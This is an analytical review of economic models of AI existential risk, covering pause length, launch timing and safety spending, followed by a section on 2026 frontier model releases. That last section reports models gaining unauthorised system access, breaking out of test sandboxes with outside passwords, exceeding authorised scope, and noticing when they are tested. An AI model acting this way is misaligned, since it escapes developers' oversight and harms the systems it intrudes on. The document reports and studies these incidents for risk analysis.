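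Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work that cuts the AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, in a world where the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain can reach 3.27% of the value of the future. Otherwise, the pause slightly lowers welfare. In Jones's model, a planner with a γ of 2 would run this AI for only about five years, so the larger cut would lower her total extinction risk by about half a percentage point (own arithmetic).

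Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10%. In two cases, the best pauses last 5 and 13 years and reduce the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. In August 2025 he reported that his code for this part had found local optima instead of global ones, and that the corrected code favours a pause in cases where the original did not. His first impression that pauses are rarely worthwhile is therefore unreliable.

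### Passing through danger faster

Jones's planner can end the danger by switching off the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a society whose existing dangers would remain even if it halted progress.

In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose a society would spend 50 years at a yearly risk of 0.1%, then 50 years at 1%, and then be safe. Its chance of survival is 58%. If it progresses twice as fast, it reaches the 1% stage 25 years earlier, so for a time its yearly risk is ten times higher than it would have been. But it spends half as long in each stage, so its chance of survival rises to 76% (own arithmetic). If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress.

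The hazard might fall because richer societies spend more on safety. In the second model, each advance raises the hazard unless the society gives up consumption to reduce it. Long-term survival then requires two conditions. Spending all new output on safety must be enough to lower the hazard without making people poorer, and γ must be above 1. If both hold, the best policy produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the hazard rises while extra consumption is still very valuable and falls once people have plenty. The same satiation that leads Jones's planner to refuse growth that carries extinction risk leads this planner to spend on safety.

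In their illustration, γ is 1.5, the present hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden jump of ten years' progress immediately raises the hazard to about 0.12% a year, but it also raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain depends on the society following the best policy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner name several things that could reverse the result:

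- **Uneven progress.** Their argument covers an acceleration of everything that affects risk. In their counterexample, dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed timetable. A society that would have had some chance of surviving for ever can then lose it entirely.
- **Danger from the act of discovery.** If the risk comes from developing technologies and not from having them, speed has no effect when a year of doubled progress is twice as dangerous, as in Jones's models. If it is more than twice as dangerous, speed increases the total risk unless safety policy makes up for it. Halting completely is then the safest course.
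- **Bad policy.** If governments fail badly enough and for long enough to buy the safety that growth makes affordable, slowing down can be safer.

The first exception matters most for AI, because a company that speeds up AI does not speed up safety research, law and public institutions by the same amount. The authors say that supporting protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all technology, and that their result is not an argument against regulation.

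According to the December 2025 revision, faster growth can raise the risk from new experiments, so the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, quotes the passage that makes this point but overlooks the risk from faster growth when it claims that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure".

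According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model tied risk to consumption, whereas technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The newer model also ties risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum post, raises the possibility that present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. Crossing the peak faster is still safer if society will cross it anyway, but a society that could stay where it is faces the standard choice of whether to cross. With a present hazard of 0.01% a year and a discount rate of 0.1%, it should refuse if the total risk of crossing is above about 9% (own arithmetic).

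### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of GDP should go towards making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP by limiting activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

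Jones's baseline is a one-shot extinction risk of 1% ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The planner counts only people alive today. Jones finds that the planner should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present one. Across ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. In a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

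These figures appear to rest on a mistake about units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but income in decades, so each life counts ten times too much. With matching units, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk brings a benefit of about 42 cents, so the planner should spend nothing. If she also cares about one future generation, she should spend about 2.7% of GDP. The original 15.8% is right for an extinction risk of 10%, and 8.3% is right for a risk of 5% (own arithmetic).

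The case for large spending therefore depends on whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari doubts such figures, because people judge small probabilities badly and their answers depend on how a question is worded. He also quotes critics who consider the survey slanted towards fears of extinction.

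In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assess scenarios that range from unprecedented abundance to human extinction. According to the abstract of the 2026 revision, even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. In Jones's model with the units corrected, a 1% risk justifies such investments only if the planner cares about future generations or if spending works better than Jones assumes.

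Lashkari also questions whether a society can choose its safety spending separately from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. He asks whether the death of every individual is the right measure of extinction, and whether the planner should be averse to ambiguity. A maxmin planner who thinks the risk could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, but knows how well spending works, plans for 10% and spends 15.8% of GDP. If she also thinks the spending might have no effect, her worst case is a 10% extinction risk that money cannot reduce, and she spends nothing (own arithmetic).

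## When to launch superintelligence: the models of Binder and Bostrom

Jones's planner decides how long to keep a dangerous AI running, but a society that means to build superintelligence eventually must also decide when to launch it. In the standard choice, the one-shot risk p never changes, so a society that learns only from its own survival should launch immediately or never. If safety research lowers p every year, waiting makes the launch safer but exposes the society to the yearly risk for longer.

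### Binder's rule

In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

The rule takes a few steps to derive. Suppose humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard h until it launches, a launch in year t causes extinction with probability p(t), and a successful launch ends all danger. The chance of reaching the safe future is then

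W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion h, and it raises the second as p falls. W is highest when the two effects cancel, which is when

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h,

where p′ is the yearly change in p. "Safety improvement" here means growth in the chance of success. If p falls at a constant proportional rate s, the condition becomes p = h/(h + s), and the society should launch once the risk has dropped to that level.

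Suppose launching carries a 10% risk of extinction that falls at a rate of 10% a year, while the society faces a yearly hazard of 0.1%. The chance of a successful launch initially grows by about 1.1% a year, eleven times the hazard, so the society should wait. It should launch once the risk falls to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes about 23 years. The total chance of extinction is then about 3.2%, including 2.3 points from waiting, compared with 10% for launching at once (own arithmetic). If the hazard never goes away, the society should launch eventually even if the system stays very dangerous.

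Risk aversion has no effect on this date, because Binder's model has only two outcomes, so REU ranks plans by their chance of success. The date does depend on the hazard. At 1% a year, the threshold rises to 9% and the wait shrinks to about one year (own arithmetic). A government that dreads its own fall as much as human extinction faces a larger hazard than humanity does, so it would launch sooner.

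### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom starts from the risk everyone faces of dying from ordinary causes. He cites several writers, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a roulette player who puts the gun down goes on living, but people who decline superintelligence will keep dying, as 170,000 do every day. He therefore prefers to compare the launch to surgery for a heart patient.

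The analogy fits each living person better than it fits humanity. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century, but humanity will go on because people have children. A failed launch would also end humanity.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

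(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The launch decision is the standard choice between a one-time and a recurring risk, in which the yearly risk is unusually large. In the formula p < h/(h + d), h is the 2.4-percentage-point drop in the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and the remaining death rate of 0.07% acts as the discount rate d. Adding a 3% yearly discount rate lowers the limit on p from 97% to 44% (own arithmetic).

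### How long to wait

Next Bostrom lets safety work lower the launch risk over time. Rearranging the formula in his appendix, a person with death rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

When m₁ is zero, this is Binder's threshold. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the threshold is 18.6%, so he would launch the system in Binder's example immediately, while its risk is still 10%. The 23-year difference between their launch dates comes almost entirely from replacing a 0.1% annual chance that humanity dies out with a 2.5% annual chance that a given person dies.

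The table shows Bostrom's best delays when safety improves by 10% a year. Each column adds an assumption to the one before it.

| Risk if launched today | Life-years only | With a 3% discount rate | And life after launch twice as good | And diminishing value of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
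| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch because it reduces the value of the centuries that a success would bring. A better life after a success brings the launch forward, but only up to a point. By his formula, when safety improves this fast and the discount rate is 3%, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34% (own arithmetic), because a short wait makes success more likely.

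The last column uses a utility function in which the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74. This corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value longer lives. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Someone with this coefficient refuses the coin flip but is only mildly cautious, accepting the same gamble once the chance of winning passes 60% (own arithmetic). At the best launch date in the last column, the risk of killing everyone is still between 18% and 22% in every row but the first.

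An early launch is best when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting gains little. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow. With a 3% discount rate, a 95% starting risk and progress of 0.1% a year, the best delay is 784 years. One of Bostrom's undiscounted results appears to be an error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but his formula gives about 31.

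The model's constant death rate is a larger problem. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or only about 0.76% of the world's population, because most people are young and most deaths come late in life. The best launch date depends on the death rate at the time, so the model makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. If the rate stayed at 0.76%, the best delay for a 20% launch risk would be about 11 years in the first column instead of eight months. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, since the death rate will rise as the present population ages (own arithmetic).

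Age matters for the same reason. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. Counting only years of life, she gains nothing from a launch this year instead of next year, and she should want to wait as long as safety is improving at all and she has not begun to age. Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year should accept a launch risk of up to 32% (own arithmetic). Bostrom recognises this conflict between people's interests and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore makes his best date earlier. The date would be later if years beyond about seventy added little to a life, but he rejects that view. He notes that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent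 health.

### Short pauses and safety tests

Safety work probably will not advance steadily. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when researchers can first study a finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year thereafter.

If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each pause ends when a period of faster progress ends. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, so a system with a starting risk of 50% is launched at about 26% (own arithmetic). If the society can also choose how fast to reach the point where the system exists, it should often get there quickly and then pause, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor,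 slow to berth". For example, if that point is five years away by default and the starting risk is 20%, the society should reach it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

The length of the best pause depends on the ordinary death rate. If medicine lowered that rate to one in 1,400 a year before the launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% and a discount rate of 1.5% would be 14.9 years. If near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause at a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

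Bostrom also models a society that does not know how dangerous its system is. The society initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Every time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests identify very dangerous systems but provide little information about moderately dangerous ones. For example, a system with a 10% risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20% risk (own arithmetic).

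Even these weak tests improve the outcome a little. With a finished system available today, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years, cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and raise expected utility by 3.6%. If progress in the five-year stretch is 10% a year instead of 5%, the tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility still rises by about 3%, because the society launches safe systems sooner and holds dangerous ones back. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

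Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong, including starting too early, driving the work to less scrupulous developers, and hardening into a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and the optimal pause in his models is often longer than a year.

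### What risk weighting changes

Bostrom's cautious chooser has a curved utility function. If she instead followed REU with r(x) = xᵏ, she would accept the simple gamble when

(1 − p)ᵏ × 1,400 > 40.

The limit on p is the same if she also applies her risk function to the yearly chance of dying, because that divides both sides by k. The table gives her limits. It also gives the minimum chance of success she needs to accept a treatment that will either double her remaining life or kill her, and the risk at which she launches if she can wait and safety improves by 10% a year (own arithmetic).

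| Risk function | Success rate needed to double her life | Launch now or never, no discounting | Launch now or never, 3% discount rate | Risk at the best launch date, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (expected value) | 50% | 97% | 44% | 18.6% |
| x² | 71% | 83% | 37% | 18.5% |
| x⁵ | 87% | 51% | 26% | 18.0% |
| x¹⁰ | 93% | 30% | 18% | 16.4% |

Even the chooser in the last row should accept a 30% chance of immediate death from launching superintelligence. She would refuse a treatment that doubled her remaining life unless it worked at least 93% of the time, but superintelligence multiplies her remaining life by 35. If she refuses to launch, her yearly risk of dying still adds up to near-certain death within decades, and her risk aversion counts against that too.

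Risk aversion has almost no effect on the best launch date. Moving from r(x) = x to r(x) = x¹⁰ lowers the risk at launch by only about two percentage points, which adds about 14 months to the wait. The decision-maker would lose the same long life whether she died before the launch or in it, and her risk function magnifies both risks by the same power. Greater risk aversion favours delay only because of the few years she is sure to enjoy while waiting. Disagreements about launch dates are therefore unlikely to come from different levels of risk aversion. The death rate, the pace of safety work and whose lives count affect the date much more.

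### From one patient to all of humanity

A fatal operation kills one patient, but Bostrom's models use the chance that a launch kills everyone. He says in a footnote that this figure could also be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His calculation, like that of Jones's planner, treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of people.

A commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper used this equivalence to argue that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking, so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it is arguably better, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally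 from letting technology advance, and that it would leave people with very unequal lives. His reply explains why someone might reject the lottery, but it gives no reason to prefer the gamble with everyone's life.

Someone averse to catastrophes considers the deaths in a failed launch worse because they happen together. But the launch risk she accepts again depends on the period over which she counts deaths. Suppose she measures how bad a period is by the square of the number of people now alive who die in it. If she counts by year, she accepts a risk of at most 1.2%, because ordinary deaths are spread over many years. If she counts by century, she accepts up to 84%, because nearly everyone alive today dies in the first century anyway (own arithmetic). Catastrophe aversion therefore doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable as long as she counts only people who already exist.

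Counting later generations does give one. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out once everyone now alive has lived out their remaining 40 years. Otherwise it continues at its present size for Y more years. A successful launch gives present people their 1,400 years and makes the later Y years certain, while a failed launch kills everyone immediately. The table shows the largest launch risk that each chooser should accept if the choice is to launch now or never and future years are not discounted (own arithmetic).

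| Years of later generations (Y) | Expected value | r(x) = x² | r(x) = x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 83% | 30% |
| 1,400 | 54% | 35% | 15% |
| 14,000 | 18% | 14% | 11% |
| 140,000 | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The first row is Bostrom's case. In lower rows, the limit approaches 10% for every chooser, because that is the risk humanity would face without superintelligence. Someone who cares mostly about future generations compares total extinction risks, as Binder does, so her attitude to risk hardly matters. Moving from the first row to the third lowers the expected-value limit by 79 percentage points, which is more than switching from expected value to extreme caution lowers the limit in any row.

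A small concern for later generations also delays the optimal launch by many years. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, the optimal launch is after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%, with an average life expectancy of 774 years. If people alive today would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 16% (own arithmetic). They can halve the chance of extinction while losing so little life expectancy because it changes little with the launch date near its maximum.

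### Criticism and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's decision to consider only people now alive. He calls this restriction a deniability clause that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions without having to take responsibility for them. He also complains that Bostrom counts well-being and largely ignores what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

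Bostrom argues that people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live, which favors an earlier launch, and the old want their grandchildren to be safe, which favors a later one. This holds among living people, but not for concern about people yet to be born, who have no elderly relatives whom an earlier launch could save.

The consent objection is the strongest. Bostrom does not discuss consent, while Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before any launch. The surgery analogy supports Haggstrom, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. A launch would put everyone at risk, including 20-year-olds who would do better to wait and the many people who do not want to live 1,400 years. Even a majority vote could still expose billions of people to a risk they had refused.

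Some forum commenters argued that existing people do care about the future of humanity, so a calculation on their behalf should include it. Others disagreed, pointing to falling birth rates and to how little governments do for distant generations. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but sees it as one possible component of a more plausible view. He thought it worth working out separately, as he had done with the opposite view in earlier papers. He added that concern for present citizens describes government behavior better, though imperfectly, than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The evidence about budgets and birth rates shows that people discount posterity heavily, but not that they are indifferent to whether it exists. In the table above, even a modest weight on later generations changes the verdict.

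Another complaint was that longevity medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence, so the choice is not between superintelligence and death by ordinary ageing. Bostrom shows what would follow if mortality fell but does not estimate how likely that is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, though he thinks it has been slow so far.

Several commenters also pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a small group used the system to enslave everyone else. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the 97% limit would fall to 49% for an expected-value maximiser and to 28% for a chooser with r(x) = x² (own arithmetic). Risk weighting matters more here than in the choice of launch date because the bad outcome is now far worse than anything that waiting could bring.

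In the basic versions of the model, the remaining delay shrinks as time passes, because the launch threshold does not depend on the date and the safety work already done is not lost. If the best delay is three years today, it will be two years a year from now. Bostrom notes that the launch could still be postponed forever if people dread an imminent launch much more than a distant one, or if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting. A decision-maker who gives extra weight to certainty, like the society that kept scheduling and cancelling its gamble, could also postpone the launch forever.

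Bostrom labels the paper version 1.0 and says that it does not by itself support any policy. In the working-paper version he writes that, once we count both sides, it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version he writes that this "becomes plausible", which is easier to defend because so much depends on the assumed death rate. He also says there that he had planned a second analysis, from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but set it aside and might never write it. Binder's model is a minimal version of that analysis.

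## Successive AI releases in 2026: one gamble or many

Binder and Bostrom each model a single launch, after which either the danger has passed or everyone is dead. In 2026, AI developers released one frontier model after another, judged the danger of each, and several times held something back.

### The record from June to December

Anthropic announced a new model on 9 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and said that more capable ones would arrive "in the coming months". Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Opus 5 followed in July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic released the latest versions on 9 November and announced them in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

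Its rival OpenAI lists even more frequent releases, with at least seven models in eleven weeks, from GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in mid-November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

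At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

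Anthropic's risk ratings changed during these months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the risk "remains" low and refers to a general report from August. Anthropic rated the risk as low again in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

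### Adding up the separate judgements

Stefánsson calls a catastrophic risk qualitative when people know only how its probability compares with other probabilities. A rating of "low rather than very low" gives only this kind of comparison, so a society that wants the option with the lower total risk cannot add up such ratings over twenty releases.

Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per release. Twenty releases then carry a total risk of about 9.5% if the risks are independent, but only 0.5% if one shared fact determines the outcome of every release. At OpenAI's autumn pace, one company would make twenty releases in about seven months. The table adds two cases in between (own arithmetic).

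| How the risks of the releases are linked | Risk of one release | Risk of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| One shared fact decides them all | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| There is a 5% chance of a shared flaw, which would give each release a 10% risk | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Half of each release's risk comes from a shared fact and half is its own | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| All the risks are independent | 0.5% | 9.5% |

However the risks are linked, the total risk is at least the largest single risk and at most their sum, which is 10% here. The separate judgements alone therefore determine the total only to within a factor of twenty.

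### Signs of a shared cause

This is the common-cause risk of the earlier urn examples, and there is some evidence of it from 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a security failure and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so they had persisted through at least one release.

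The change in rating from "very low" to "low" also suggests that successive models' risks are linked. The incidents made Anthropic less certain about its models in general, and the new rating carried over to later releases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the source of these ratings, assesses several models together and argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That argument requires successive models to have something in common, because if their risks were fully independent, a good record with Mythos 5 would be no evidence about Mythos 5.1.

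Shared causes do not explain all of the risk, though, because a dangerous tendency can vary widely between versions of a model. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

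OpenAI's results show that a good test result for one model may be weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Within weeks it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the same kind of behaviour. The two findings may come from different tests, so they do not prove that the newer model was worse, but they suggest that developers have to check for this behaviour in each new model.

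Tests alone could hardly establish a risk as low as 0.5%. A developer would need about 600 test cases without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than 0.5% of the time. Keeping the total risk of twenty independent releases to 0.5% would mean limiting each to 0.025%, and showing that for one model would take about 12,000 cases without a failure (own arithmetic). Even then, the result would hold only for situations like those in the test.

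The tests are a possible common cause, because if developers use similar tests for every release, a blind spot in those tests affects every rating at once. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's remark that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Such suspicions could explain some of the drop from 39% to 3.1%.

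Counting releases may also be the wrong way to count exposures. The incidents at both companies happened during testing or training, and the Claude models involved were running without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic judges in its August report that misaligned behaviour is less likely to cause catastrophic harm when customers use its models than when the company uses them internally. If so, most of the danger comes from running a model internally, whether or not the company ever releases it. A year without releases could still be dangerous, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra removed only part of its risk.

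### Ignoring small risks one at a time

A developer might reason that each release adds too little risk to matter. Many regulators use a similar rule, the *de minimis* principle, which lets them ignore any risk below some threshold probability. Stefánsson and the philosopher Björn Lundgren use a dilemma to reject this principle in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020).

Suppose the threshold applies to each risk separately, and a person is certain to die tomorrow in one of a million equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of one in a million, so a rule that ignores risks of that size ignores her certain death. Applying the rule to her total risk of dying avoids this absurd result, but then whoever uses it has to know all the ways in which she might die. Ordinary decision-makers have neither the information nor the time for that. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that such thresholds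 have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide.

Their first case applies directly to AI. A regulator who ignored any risk below 1% per release would ignore a hundred independent releases at 0.5% each, which together carry a 39% risk of catastrophe (own arithmetic). The second case also describes a real difficulty, since adding up the risks requires a list of every dangerous model, including those that companies use only internally.

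thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of Anthropic's November system card, gives a recent example of this kind of judgement. The reviewer agrees that the latest small gain in the model's biological skills probably did not cross the danger line, but doubts that the method would catch the crossing in advance: "The frog continues to boil." Someone can accept every one of these judgements and still expect one of them to be wrong eventually.

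Defenders of thresholds can rightly say that nobody has time to investigate every tiny risk, but this supports a threshold for the total risk over a stated period better than one for each release. The dilemma also doesn't count against judging releases one by one if the developer weighs each release's 0.5% risk in full against the benefits. The error is rounding that risk down to zero, and it is worse if, as Taleb warns, one small risk of ruin leads to the next.

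### Caps per release and caps per year

Nuclear safety rules measure risk by time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark, which is a guideline and not a strict legal limit, is one accident that seriously damages the core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A plant that runs twice as long accumulates twice as much risk. Engineers can estimate the rate because they have data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail.

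Amodei's proposed AI law would apply mainly to individual models. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. The table compares a risk cap per release with a risk cap per year, assuming the risks are independent (own arithmetic).

| Releases in a year | Yearly risk if each release may carry 0.1% | Risk allowed per release if the year may carry 0.1% |
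|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.002% |

Under a cap per release, a developer that releases ten times as often creates about ten times the yearly risk without breaking any rule. It could also split one risky upgrade into several that each pass. A yearly cap prevents both and can cover the months of internal use. Amodei also wants measures to control the pace of development, and limiting both the number of models and the risk of each amounts to a yearly cap.

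Yearly caps still let risk accumulate over longer periods, and a cap on each reactor does not limit the combined risk of all reactors. If about ninety American reactors each ran exactly at the benchmark for 40 years, the chance of at least one core accident would be about 30% (own arithmetic). A country can tolerate that risk because most such accidents would kill few people and the industry would learn from them. No one could learn from an extinction, so a cap on extinction risk would have to cover all AI developers together for as long as the danger lasts.

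The larger obstacle to a yearly cap on risk is measurement, because nobody has data on misaligned AI comparable to the pump failure rates that engineers use to estimate accident risk. A cap of 0.1% means little when the best available estimate is only "low". A rule for each release at least gives someone a definite point at which to refuse it. A sensible regulator would keep that rule and also require developers to report an estimate, however rough, of their total risk for the year.

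### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The calculations so far assume that a single model causes the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

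Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has damaged public debate, criminals hack household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, people no longer believe their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier damage leaves societies unable to recover.

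The decisive hypothesis fits the one-shot model if a single system causes the danger and that system's success would end the danger. It can also fit the recurring model if every new system brings another chance of takeover. Kasirzadeh's hypotheses differ in the causes they describe, and this difference does not settle how often a society is exposed.

The accumulative hypothesis creates a problem for both models, because each release may have no chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Suppose that each of twenty releases has a 10% chance of causing a serious disruption, and that society can absorb three disruptions but not a fourth. An assessment of any one release in an undamaged world would correctly put its risk of causing collapse at zero. The chance of collapse over the whole series is 13%, or zero if society fully recovers from each disruption before the next release (own arithmetic).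 In such a case, speeding up recovery could reduce the risk more than making each release safer.

Decisive and accumulative risks also call for different kinds of regulation. Kasirzadeh compares control of decisive risks to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict development rules and emergency plans. Accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole system. Kasirzadeh recommends both.

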